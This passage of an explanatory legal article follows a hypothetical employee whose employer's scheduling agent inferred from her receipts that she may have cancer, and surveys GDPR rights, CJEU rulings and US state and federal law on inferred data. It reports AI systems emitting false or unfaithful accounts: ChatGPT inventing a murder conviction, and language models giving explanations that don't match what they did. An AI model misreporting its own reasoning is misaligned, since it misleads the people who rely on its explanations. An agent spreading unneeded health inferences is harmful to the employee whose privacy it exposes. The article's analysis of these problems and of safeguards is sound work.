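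The AEPD also recommends the "rule of 2", a simple check from cybersecurity. An agent shouldn't process input that nobody controls, have access to sensitive information and act without human supervision all at the same time. Dana's agent does all three, because it reads outside websites, sees HR records and sends summaries by itself. Her employer would have to remove one of these abilities, most easily by having someone approve the summaries. The AEPD says this person needs the competence, authority and time to overrule the agent. The reviewer also can't be Dana's manager, who would learn about the hospital from the draft.

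The AEPD proposes filters, perhaps using a small language model, that check an agent's intermediate reasoning for unnecessary special category data as it passes between steps. The filter that did well in Yang and colleagues' tests checked only the final answer, so their results are weak evidence of how well filtering between steps would work.

The AEPD wants employers to consider separate memories for different kinds of processing, individual cases and users, to set strict deadlines for deletion, and to switch off persistent memory for risky subtasks. It also warns that an agent can retrieve text it wrote earlier from memory and use it as material for new text. The ICO expects false information in memory to affect many later decisions. Depending on where the information is stored, fixing it can be as easy as resetting a preference or as hard as changing the model.

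The guide gives reasons both for and against keeping logs. Without records of what the agent read and concluded, the employer can't trace the note back to the receipts, but keeping those records stores the guess in a second place. The AEPD therefore proposes that shared components such as the language model log only where a request came from and its type, while the employer keeps the content separately for each kind of processing, under its own deletion rules.

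Such logs make it possible to look for inferences after the fact. Darapaneni and colleagues generated an artificial log of 6,000 accounts for their loan agent and built in a bias against accounts that the agent inferred belonged to women. The agent proposed harsh measures against those accounts 6 percentage points more often than against others of equal risk, and the audit detected this from the log. The agent had mislabelled the sex of 902 account holders, 314 of whom faced a harsh measure. This was a modest test, because the researchers had planted the bias themselves. The method also depends on the agent having written its inference down, so it would find much less if an agent treated people differently without recording why.

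European guidance on these matters is still incomplete. In its annual report, published in May, the EDPB (2026) announced joint guidelines with the European Commission, planned for before the end of the year, on how the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, fits with data protection law. The newest publications listed that spring on the EDPB's *Artificial intelligence* page concerned outside experts and a proposed law on biotechnology. In the UK, the ICO is revising its guidance on automated decisions after the Data (Use and Access) Act changed the rules.

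### Secrets made from unclassified facts

The "need to know" principle comes from the handling of state secrets, where officials have long known that harmless facts can be sensitive in combination. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows unclassified items to be classified as a compilation if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the standard for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. Dana's calendar and receipts combine in much the same way.

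Under the order, only an official with original classification authority can classify new information, and that official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. An employee or contractor without this authority who produces something they believe should be classified must send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide, and protect it in the meantime.

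Under the GDPR, Dana's note was health data as soon as the agent wrote it, without anyone having to decide so, and the employer's duties began then. This protects her even if no one notices the note, at least on paper. But it doesn't give any particular person the job of noticing, whereas the secrecy rule does. The secrecy rule, however, relies on an author who suspects that the compilation is sensitive, and an agency that ran an agent over its unclassified files could produce thousands of new associations without any such author.

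The two regimes also differ in that classification keeps the government's information from outsiders, while Dana mainly objects to what her own employer knows. An employer could still borrow the procedure by having its software hold back any new statement about an employee's health and refer it to a named person outside the employee's chain of command, such as an occupational health adviser with a duty of secrecy. That person would have to delete the statement or justify keeping it. Thirty days would be too long to wait for a decision, since the employer would be holding health data without an Article 9 exception in the meantime.

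## Can a person see, correct or erase what an agent inferred?

Under the GDPR, Dana can ask her employer for a copy of her data, have errors corrected and have unlawful records deleted. The employer normally has a month to respond. The articles that set out these rights hardly mention inferences. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) examined how far each right covers data that an organisation generated about someone. The middle column of the table gives their results from a literal reading of the articles.

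| Right | Does it cover inferred data? | What it could do about Dana's note |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Articles 13 and 14) | Ambiguous | Warn her that her employer infers health data |
| Access (Article 15) | Partly | Give her a copy |
| Rectification (Article 16) | No | Correct it, if it is false |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | Delete it, true or false |
| Restriction (Article 18) | In limited cases | Freeze it during a dispute |
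| Portability (Article 20) | Probably not | Nothing |
| Objection and automated decisions (Articles 21 and 22) | Yes | Stop the agent from using her receipts, or contest a harmful rating |

Custers and Vrabec concede that the literal reading of the GDPR is the most plausible from a legalistic point of view and matches what companies do, but they argue for a broader one. If people can only get back the data they handed over, they learn nothing new, and their rights cover the collection of data but not the analysis and decisions that follow. This is an argument about how courts should read the law, so a company that refuses a request can still point to the wording. The CJEU has since moved some way towards the broader reading.

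### Finding out about the note

Article 13 requires organisations to inform people when collecting data from them, and Article 14 applies when organisations get the data in any other way. An inference fits neither very well. Custers and Vrabec thought Article 14 might cover it, reasoning that the organisation obtained the inference from itself. The CJEU has since held that Article 14 covers data an organisation generates, first in *Másdi* in November 2024 and again in 2025.

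Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, doubt that this extends to guesses made from data the person supplied. The organisation in *Másdi* had worked from third parties' data, and Article 13 has its own rule on further uses of data. That rule would have no purpose if Article 14 applied to such guesses. Their doubt matters for Dana, because her employer got most of its records from her. But she wouldn't have learned about the cancer note under either article. According to Häuselmann and Custers, an organisation only has to name the category of data it infers, such as "health", and Dana's employer didn't know that its agent was inferring health data.

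The right of access is more useful because it covers the data itself. Custers and Vrabec point out that the GDPR's preamble lets patients see diagnoses and doctors' assessments, which come from doctors rather than patients. Häuselmann and Custers go further and read the CJEU's case law on the right to a copy as covering anything the organisation generated. Dana's employer should therefore hand over the note if she asks. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would make it easier for organisations to refuse some access requests.

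Companies often treat inferred data as a trade secret and leave it out of their replies, according to research that Häuselmann and Custers cite. Companies also complain that such data is hard to extract from their systems. Custers and Vrabec answer that a company that can extract an inference to make a decision can also extract it for the person concerned. This argument works well for a credit score but less well for an agent's notes. Those may call Dana "Employee 4417" or "the Tuesday absentee", and a search for her name would then miss them.

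### Explaining a score

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay. The national regulator ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency argued that the logic was a trade secret, lost in court in 2019, and still told her nothing more. Its earlier explanation made little sense, because it said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her showed very good credit.

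The Vienna court that had to enforce the 2019 ruling appointed an expert. So that the woman could check the explanation, the expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. It added that a company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The woman was also entitled to see the profile that had led to the refusal and to be told why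 it differed from the good score.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this.

This duty to explain applies to automated decisions with significant effects. It would cover the staffing agency's availability rating in the earlier example, but probably not the cancer note by itself. The agency could follow the court's suggestion by rerunning its agent without the taxi receipts, several times because the output varies, and telling Dana how the rating changes. Asking the agent why it gave the low rating would be riskier, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match what it did,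 and the court requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. Without logs of what the agent read, the agency could not be sure that its explanation was true.

### What it means to correct a guess

Article 16 offers two remedies. A person can have inaccurate data rectified, and can have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement.

Lawyers disagree about whether rectification covers inferences. Wachter and Mittelstadt think it doesn't cover opinions and assessments. The Advocate General in the *SCHUFA* case implied that people could correct the data behind a credit score but not the score itself, and the court didn't address the point. Häuselmann and Custers reject both views. Article 16 refers to inaccurate personal data with no exception for conclusions, and regulators' guidance from 2018 applies it to outputs as well as inputs. Häuselmann and Custers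 accept that candidates can't rewrite their exam answers and that nobody can force an organisation to change a value judgement. Their reading fits the text better, but courts have done little to test it. When they wrote, the CJEU had dealt explicitly with rectification in three judgments, all under the older directive.

A person who wants a correction has to prove the error, even though organisations have a general duty to show that their data is accurate. Häuselmann and Custers derive a standard of "objective verifiability" mainly from European and national judgments about records such as a date of birth or the date someone left school. In March 2025, after their article appeared, the CJEU decided *Deldits*, about a refugee's gender entry in a national register. The court held that an authority may ask the person for relevant and sufficient evidence, within reason. This is manageable for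 a fact on a register, but it is harder to say what evidence would disprove a prediction.

Custers and Vrabec give the example of a company that estimates someone's chance of getting cancer in the next five years at 75 percent. A probability is hard for one person to disprove, even after the five years have passed, and checking the method would require other people's data and the company's software. Custers and Vrabec also describe a system that infers a music preference with 95 percent accuracy. The listener can say the guess is wrong about her, while the company says its statistics are sound, and the law doesn't settle who is right.

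Some legal scholars conclude that predictions are neither true nor false, and that the law should ask whether they are fair. Häuselmann and Custers think the law can still require accuracy, because how accurate a prediction must be depends on its purpose. A film recommendation can be wrong fairly often without harming anyone, but an estimate that decides whether someone gets a job should meet a much higher standard. Neither the court nor the regulators have said how high, so the person has no standard to judge the prediction against.

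Probabilities about the present are easier to correct, because the person may have evidence that the system lacked, and the probability can be recalculated with it. Suppose the illness classifier from the earlier example flagged Dana, which put her chance of being ill at 27 percent. If she shows that her father's treatment accounts for all the trips behind the flag, the flag is no longer evidence about her, and her probability falls back to roughly the 2 percent that applies to all staff. The 27 percent was a fair estimate from the old records, but it is now out of date, and the GDPR requires organisations to keep data up to date where necessary.

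Inferred emotions are difficult for the opposite reason, since the person knows what they feel but can't prove it. Häuselmann and Custers cite a test in which eight commercial programs for reading emotions from faces were 48 to 62 percent accurate. If Dana's agent wrote that she seemed resentful about her hours, she would know best whether that was true, but a standard of objective evidence would give her denial little weight.

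A supplementary statement is one way to handle such disputes. Some scholars want organisations to store both versions whenever they have good reasons to disagree with the person. But the text of Article 16 offers the statement for incomplete data, not for inaccurate data, and doesn't require anyone to take it into account. Custers and Vrabec expect most systems to store it where the analysis never reads it. Agents could do better, because their memory is often ordinary text, and a model can read an objection along with it. This only works if the software keeps the inference and the objection together, since a search through separate notes may return one without the other.

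Adding a statement makes sense when the organisation has a lawful reason to keep the disputed opinion. An occupational health doctor who thinks Dana is unfit for night shifts may keep that assessment, and Dana's disagreement should be recorded with it. When the organisation had no right to the opinion, a statement would only give it a reason to keep the record.

### The true note and the false note

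If Dana does have cancer, rectification can't help her, because the note is correct and any statement she added would tell her employer more than it already knew. She needs erasure, which she can request without saying whether the guess was right.

If Dana's father is the patient, the note about her is wrong, but proving it with documents would be intrusive. A medical certificate would tell her employer more about her health than the agent had inferred, and a letter from the hospital would disclose her father's illness. Dana could argue under *Deldits* that her employer can't reasonably require more evidence than her own word, since its only evidence to the contrary is a pattern of taxi rides. The corrected record also doesn't have to name the real patient. "Reason for Tuesday absences unknown" would be accurate and reveal nothing about anyone's health.

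Dana should ask for erasure even if the employer could defend the note as an accurate record of the agent's opinion, because the employer would still be holding a guess about her health without an Article 9 exception. She would have a better claim to rectification if the employer had a lawful reason to hold a record about her health but got the facts wrong.

Häuselmann and Custers propose reversing the burden of proof for automated inferences. Once someone contests an inference, the organisation would have to correct it as requested or stop using it, unless it could show that its own interests prevail. Dana would then not need a certificate. The change would burden organisations whose predictions are useful but imperfect, such as lenders, who could expect an objection from almost everyone with a low score. The balancing test is supposed to deal with these objections, although the lender would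 apply it first.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The campaign group noyb has filed two complaints that test these rights against a language model. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a false date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI told him it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. noyb also objected that OpenAI could not say where the data came from, and quoted the company's answer that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research" (*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, 2024).

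The second complaint, from March 2025, is the Norwegian case, in which ChatGPT generated a false criminal history for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked it who he was, and the answer described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third, Fortune (2025) reported. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and working on ways to reduce such errors. noyb wants the regulator to order the company to delete the output and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

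Journalists at The Decoder tried five chatbots, including ChatGPT, and could not reproduce the story about Holmen. They noted that without the full chat history, nobody can rule out that his earlier prompts influenced the answer. noyb replied that the memory function was off and that the answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but it had not shared evidence of this. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI updated it to search the web for people's names. The update may have hidden the error without erasing it. Holmen and noyb still worry that the false information remains inside the model, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

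No decision has been reported in either complaint. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the first case alone, and the case went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, where it was still pending in late 2025 according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Irish authority has also led the Holmen case since June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing. Jansen suggests in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether a chatbot's false statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen mixed real details with invented ones, so it would be hard to call it obvious fiction.

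OpenAI's answer to Schrems shows what a company may say when the error comes from the model. Dana's employer has an easier task, because her note is text in a database that somebody can find and delete. The employer would face OpenAI's problem only if the vendor or the model provider had trained a model on the note.

### Erasing, freezing and objecting

The right to erasure covers inferred data even on Custers and Vrabec's literal reading. They still expect it to be weaker in practice, because a company can claim a greater interest in a conclusion it produced than in an email address it collected. Dana's employer can't weigh such an interest against hers, because it has no lawful ground for the note. Article 17 requires organisations to delete data they process unlawfully, with a few exceptions such as data needed for legal claims.

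Dana may not want the note erased immediately, because it is her best evidence if she plans to seek compensation. She can ask for restriction instead, which means the employer keeps the note but stops using it. Custers and Vrabec regard this right as somewhat redundant given the right to erasure, and it probably is for most people. But an employee who first demands deletion may later struggle to prove what her manager read.

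After the note is deleted, the agent can write it again because it still has the calendar and the receipts, and there will be another taxi ride next Tuesday. Custers and Vrabec describe a similar failure in local government, where an official deletes a record by hand and a nightly update from the central database restores it. An employer could tell the agent never to repeat the guess, but an instruction such as "do not mention that Dana may have cancer" would contain the guess. Removing the agent's access to the receipts is better.

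The right to object could help Dana because it applies to processing that an organisation justifies by its legitimate interests, as her employer probably would for the scheduling agent. She could object to the agent's use of her receipts without affecting the rest of her schedule. The employer may refuse only if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. That would be difficult, because the accounts department can reimburse taxis without an agent. The right is absolute for direct marketing, and Custers and Vrabec suggest considering a similarly strong right for inferred data in general.

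Portability, the right to take one's data to another company, adds nothing for Dana. Article 20 covers data that a person has "provided". Regulators interpret this to include data from observing people, such as their location, but not what a company produces by analysing that data. Someone who switches personal assistants can therefore take their messages but not the profile that the first assistant built from them. Airbnb's reputation scores fall somewhere between provided and inferred data. Custers and Vrabec regret the exclusion of inferred data because portability also lets people see what companies hold. The exclusion does protect companies from having to give their analysis to a competitor.

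Article 22 works differently because it prohibits certain automated decisions without anyone having to ask. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement, give their view and contest the result. Dana could use these rights to challenge the staffing agency's rating if the agency claimed to have her explicit consent. Custers and Vrabec note that winning such a dispute changes one decision but not the model applied to everyone else.

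### Copies of the guess

By the time Dana asks for erasure, the guess may be in several places. The agent's memory may hold the original note and a later summary of it. Many agents also keep a search index that stores each note as a list of numbers, so the agent can find notes by meaning. If the employer deletes the text but not the index entry, a search for staff with health problems may still lead to Dana's file. The employer must also delete the summary from her manager's mailbox, because the mailbox belongs to the employer, though the manager may still remember what it said.

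If the employer passed the guess to a separate company, it must tell that company about the erasure under Article 19, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Custers and Vrabec note that the GDPR requires only this notice and doesn't make the recipient's deletion automatic. Dana can ask who received the guess and send each recipient her own erasure request.

Other agents are harder to deal with because they may have acted on the guess without copying it. Suppose the agent that plans training read the note, dropped Dana from a course in the spring and recorded "limited availability". That record doesn't mention cancer, so a search for the original note wouldn't find it, and deleting the note wouldn't give her the place back. *Profiling as inferred data* (Custers, 2018) treats profiles as new data that can feed further profiling. In an example from Custers and Vrabec, an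 insurer uses people's incomes together with credit scores already calculated from those incomes, so the same information counts twice. If the income was wrong, correcting it would leave the old credit score in place until somebody recalculated it.

An employer could trace how an agent's note affected later records and decisions if each note listed its sources and the agents that had read it. The employer would then know which records to delete and which decisions to make again. This tracking is easiest to build before the agent starts work, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the chain from messages afterwards.

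All of these rights except the protection against automated decisions depend on Dana suspecting something. Häuselmann and Custers call this the awareness problem. Dana might never have heard of the note if her manager had kept quiet. Regulators have suggested that organisations let people check their own profiles, including the sources behind them. Dana's employer could likewise give each employee a page listing what the agent has stored about them. The page would not show messages already sent or what other agents recorded, but Dana could have found the note there before her manager read the summary.

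## Which US laws cover inferences made outside the health system?

If Dana worked in the United States, she would have to find out which law covered the note before she could ask to see it. HIPAA doesn't cover guesses by an employer like hers, or most consumer chatbots, even when people discuss symptoms with them. Congress has passed privacy statutes for particular industries and uses, but never a general privacy law like the GDPR. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws, and several of these expressly mention inferences. Most of the state laws protect people as customers, though, so a guess about cancer may be protected when an app makes it but not when an employer does.

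### California's definition of personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020, defines personal information to include purchases, location, employment records and "inferences drawn from any of the information identified", if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, behavior or predispositions. An exemption for staff data expired in January 2023, so the act now protects employees as well as customers. It applies only to for-profit businesses that have more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue or trade in personal information on a large scale, which would exclude many small employers.

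The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to see the information a business has "collected" about them. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's attorney general and one of his deputies, Bonta and Lee (2022), concluded that this includes inferences the business made itself. They reasoned that the act covers information collected "about" a consumer, not only from one, and that a business adds to the information it holds about a person when it makes an inference. In their view, a business must disclose an inference even if it drew it only from public records, which it need not disclose.

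According to Bonta and Lee, an inference must meet two conditions. The business must have drawn it from the kinds of information the act lists, and must have used it to create a profile. The second condition excludes some trivial cases, such as a shop that works out a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it.

Dana's note meets the first condition because calendars and receipts are on the list. Her employer might dispute the second, since nobody at the company set out to profile her. But Bonta and Lee equate creating a profile with predicting a salient characteristic, and an illness is one. The employer would have a stronger argument if the guess had appeared only in the agent's intermediate reasoning and then been discarded.

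Businesses told the state that disclosing inferences could reveal trade secrets. Bonta and Lee replied that a company's algorithm might be a trade secret, but the act requires the company to disclose only what the algorithm produced about one person. They had seen no concrete example of an inference that was itself a trade secret. A business that withholds an inference as a trade secret must prove that it is one, and a blanket reference to proprietary information isn't enough. Courts give attorney general opinions weight but need not follow them.

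The CCPA's right to deletion covers information that a business collected "from" the consumer. If the right to see information "about" the consumer includes the cancer note because "about" is broader than "from", then the right to delete probably doesn't include it. Dana could read the note but have no clear right to make her employer erase it. The right to correct inaccurate information, which voters added in 2020, isn't limited to information collected from the consumer. If a business refuses to correct health information, the person can have a statement of up to 250 words added to the record.

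The act also gives people a right to limit how businesses use sensitive personal information, including health information, unless a business collects or processes it "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". The CJEU rejected this intention test in *Meta Platforms*. An employer that pays for Dana's taxis has no such purpose, so the right doesn't cover her receipts. The employer would say it has no such purpose in using the agent either, because it bought the agent to plan schedules.

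Purpose matters less under regulations that took effect in January 2026. A business must do a risk assessment before it uses automated processing to infer things such as an employee's health or performance from systematic observation. An employer that had done one for the scheduling agent would probably have noticed the combination of a calendar and an expenses system.

### Colorado's 24-hour rule

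Colorado's privacy act, in force since July 2023, requires consent for processing sensitive data, including data "revealing" a health condition. The state attorney general's rules extend this to inferences that a controller makes from personal data, alone or in combination with other data, and that are "used to indicate" someone's health, religion, ethnic origin, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship (Code of Colorado Regulations, *Defined Terms*). Browsing history in general may be ordinary data, but it becomes sensitive once a company infers someone's sexual orientation from it.

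Colorado therefore applies one of the four tests for Dana's taxi receipts, which is whether somebody has actually drawn the inference. An earlier version of the rules also gave the example of a company using location data to infer that someone attended a mosque. According to Captain Compliance's *Colorado Attorney General’s Office Finalizes Latest Colorado Privacy Act Rulemaking*, the state removed this example in 2025 because precise location had become sensitive data in its own right.

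Under the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*, a company can make sensitive inferences about people over 13 without consent if it meets four conditions. The purpose must be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context, and the company must permanently delete the inference within 24 hours. It must not share the inference with anyone, including its own processors and affiliates, or use the data for any purpose other than the one it disclosed. The company must also describe the inferences and the deletion schedule in its privacy notice.

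A shop that guesses what a visitor wants and soon deletes the guess could meet these conditions, but few AI agents could. Agent memory is designed to keep information for more than a day, and a company that rents its language model from a provider shares every inference with a processor. Most companies that run agents on customers' data in Colorado will therefore need consent if the agents infer anything about health.

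### Washington and data derived by algorithm

Washington State passed its My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Larger businesses have had to comply since March 2024 and small ones since June 2024. The act covers health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data", including data produced by machine learning. It defines collecting data to include inferring it, so the duties that begin with collection also apply to inferences, as they do in Australia.

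A business needs consent to collect health data unless it needs the data to provide something the person asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorization to sell it. Suppose Dana lives in Seattle and a taxi company infers from her destinations that she is a patient. The company doesn't need to know this to drive her, so it would need her consent to make the inference.

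The right to deletion is also stronger than California's or Europe's. It applies to health data "concerning" the consumer, wherever the data came from. A company that deletes the data must tell everyone it shared the data with, and they must delete it too. People can also sue under the state's consumer protection law, which most state privacy laws don't allow.

The act defines consumers as people acting in an individual or household context and excludes those acting in an employment context. Dana could therefore use it against the taxi app but not against her employer, even if both made the same guess from the same rides.

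### A right to question the result

Minnesota's privacy act, in force since July 2025, gives people rights over conclusions drawn about them as well as over their data. If a company profiles someone to help make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or housing, that person may "question the result of the profiling". The company must give the reason and, where feasible, explain what the person could have done to get a different decision and what they could do next time. The person can also review the data used and, if the decision was based on inaccurate data, have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

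This resembles the explanation the CJEU required in Dun & Bradstreet, with a clearer remedy. But a company only has to reconsider its decision if the data was inaccurate. If Dana's receipts and calendar are correct and the mistake is in what the software concluded from them, the company may argue that there is nothing to correct. Whether that argument works depends largely on whether the profile itself counts as "personal data" used in the decision. It reasonably could, because the act defines personal data broadly, but the wording on reconsideration seems to have been written to address faulty inputs.

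Connecticut amended its privacy act in 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 July 2026. The right of access now includes "any inferences about the consumer" that a company derived from personal data. California's right of access also covers inferences, but through its attorney general's interpretation of the statute. Connecticut's exception for trade secrets remains. The amendments also give consumers a right to question profiling, like Minnesota's, but consumers can have a decision reconsidered with corrected data only if it concerns housing. The act now applies to companies that handle the personal data of at least 35,000 residents, down from 100,000, or almost any sensitive data.

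| State | How the law reaches inferences | In force since | Covers an employer's guess about staff? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Counts inferences used for a profile as personal information | 2020, and 2023 for staff | Yes | Attorney general and privacy agency |
| Colorado | Requires consent for inferences about health and other sensitive traits | July 2023 | No | Attorney general and district attorneys |
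| Washington | Counts inferring health data as collecting it | March 2024 | No | Attorney general and individuals |
| Minnesota | Lets people question the result of profiling | July 2025 | No | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | Gives access to inferences and lets people question profiling | July 2026 | No | Attorney general |

### Applicant scores and a law from 1970

The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects workers, or at least job applicants. Congress passed it in 1970 to regulate consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile files on people for lenders, insurers and employers. The law defines a "consumer report" as a communication from one of these agencies that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, "personal characteristics, or mode of living" and is used to help decide whether they get credit, insurance or a job. The definition doesn't distinguish facts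 from inferences.

An employer that wants a report must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The agency that compiles the report must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. Someone who proves a willful violation can claim $100 to $1,000 without showing any loss, so they need not prove harm from an inference that stayed in a database.

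Two job applicants are testing whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to AI hiring software. In January 2026, Kistler and Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job candidates for large employers, in a California state court under the act and the state's own law on investigative reports (*Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*). They allege that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success and compiled dossiers on them, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The software also allegedly labelled people as a "team player" or "introvert" before any human had read their applications, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Eightfold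 of using data scraped from social media profiles and other online sources.

Eightfold moved the case to federal court and in April asked the court to dismiss the claims. It argued that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers build into their own systems and use internally to analyze what applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The case was still undecided at the start of October, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) listed it among those testing vendors' liability.

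Eightfold has a helpful precedent in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). A couple sued the mortgage company Fannie Mae because its software had wrongly reported to lenders that the couple had been through a foreclosure. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because it had supplied a tool that the lenders used to assemble and evaluate information. Eightfold can describe its own product in the same way.

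The applicants' best response is probably to point to the scraped data. A tool that sorts the applications an employer already holds resembles Fannie Mae's software, while a company that gathers information about applicants from elsewhere and sells its assessment of them does roughly what credit bureaus do. If Eightfold shows that it used only what applicants submitted, it may well win on the Fannie Mae precedent.

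Even if the applicants win, the act doesn't guarantee them access to their scores. People can ask a reporting agency for everything in their file, but Congress excluded credit scores and "any other risk scores or predictors" from that request. Applicants might still see a score in the copy of the report that an employer must provide before rejecting them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the act, said in October 2024 that the act could cover algorithmic scores of workers, but withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

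The Fair Credit Reporting Act wouldn't help Dana with the cancer note, because her employer made the guess from its own records for its own use and didn't buy a report. That would change if the agent's vendor combined several employers' records and sold availability ratings to companies deciding whether to hire her.

### The Federal Trade Commission and health apps

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. Breaking a privacy promise counts as deception. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that people can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. People can hardly avoid injury from an inference they never learn of, so the second condition is often the easiest to meet.

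The FTC has applied this power to inferences directly. In December 2024 it accused the location data company Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive characteristics, including health decisions and religious views, that the company had derived from people's movements. The company settled. An earlier case, against the online therapy service BetterHelp, involved a simpler inference. BetterHelp had given Facebook its users' email addresses, and anyone who knew where the addresses came from could tell that their owners had sought therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

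The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule against health apps that HIPAA doesn't bind. A company that keeps personal health records must notify its users and the FTC if somebody obtains users' data without authorization, including when the company itself shared the data without permission. When the FTC revised the rule in 2024, it explained that health data can include information inferred from unrelated data such as location and recent purchases. The rule limits disclosure but doesn't stop an app from making inferences for its own use.

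The rule also covers only records managed primarily for the individual. Dana's employer manages its agent's memory for itself, so the rule doesn't apply to the note. Dana can't sue under either of these powers. She could complain to the FTC, but the agency would decide whether to pursue her case.

### Health assistants and the 2026 bill

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026 and opened it to all US users in July. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, and the assistant uses that information in its answers. HIPAA protects the records while the hospital holds them. Once a patient sends a copy to a consumer service like this one, HIPAA doesn't cover that copy or what the assistant infers from it.

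The user then depends on the company's promises and on the laws above. At launch, OpenAI said it would keep health conversations and memories separate from other chats and would not train its foundation models on them. The FTC could treat breaking these promises as deception. The FTC's breach rule probably applies too, since the assistant draws on several sources to keep a record for the user. In Washington State, OpenAI can infer what it needs to answer a user's question, but it would need consent for inferences made for another purpose, such as advertising. California's medical confidentiality law treats some apps that store medical information as health care providers. Someone whose assistant wrongly concludes that they have diabetes has the same rights as someone who has it.

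People also discuss health in ordinary chats, which the special promises don't cover. Some of these chats are about the health of friends or relatives who have no account and accepted no terms.

The *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), proposed in June 2026 by Representative Mary Gay Scanlon and Senator Elizabeth Warren, would ban data brokers from selling or transferring health and location data, "whether declared or inferred", and ban anyone else from selling it to them. Health data would include what people reveal through prompts to an AI system. Companies could face penalties of up to 15 percent of their parent company's annual revenue. Injured people could sue within six years of actually learning the facts, which would help people who aren't told what has been inferred about them.

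The House text of the proposal covers only sales and other transfers of the data, although a summary on Capitol Releases says the proposal also bans collection. It also depends on who is a broker, meaning a company that sells data it "did not collect directly" from the people concerned. A chatbot company that sold its users' prompts to a broker would break the proposed law, but one that sold them to an insurer might not, because it got the prompts from the users themselves. If it instead sold a diagnosis that software had inferred from a conversation, it might be a broker, because it is not clear that the company collected the diagnosis directly.

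Warren and three colleagues introduced the Senate companion bill, the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 13 July, when it went to the Commerce Committee. Neither version would affect Dana's employer, because it sold no data.

### Dana in Sacramento and Denver

Suppose Dana's employer has offices in California and Colorado, is large enough to fall under both states' laws, and runs the same agent in both offices. That agent has written the cancer note, and a second agent, which plans training, has dropped her from a course because of it.

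In Sacramento, she can ask her employer for the inferences it holds about her, which should include the note. The employer has 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. If the note is false, she can ask for a correction, but her right to have it deleted is doubtful. If her employer ignores her, she can complain to the attorney general or the state's privacy agency, but she can't sue under the CCPA, which allows private suits only over data breaches. From January 2027, state regulations will also require employers to give notice, and in some cases an opt-out, when software largely replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including decisions about allocating work.

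In Denver, Dana has no right to see the note because Colorado's privacy act doesn't treat employees as consumers. The strict conditions for sensitive inferences therefore protect her employer's customers but not its staff. Byte Back (2024) noted that the act first gave employees rights when the state added rules on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans.

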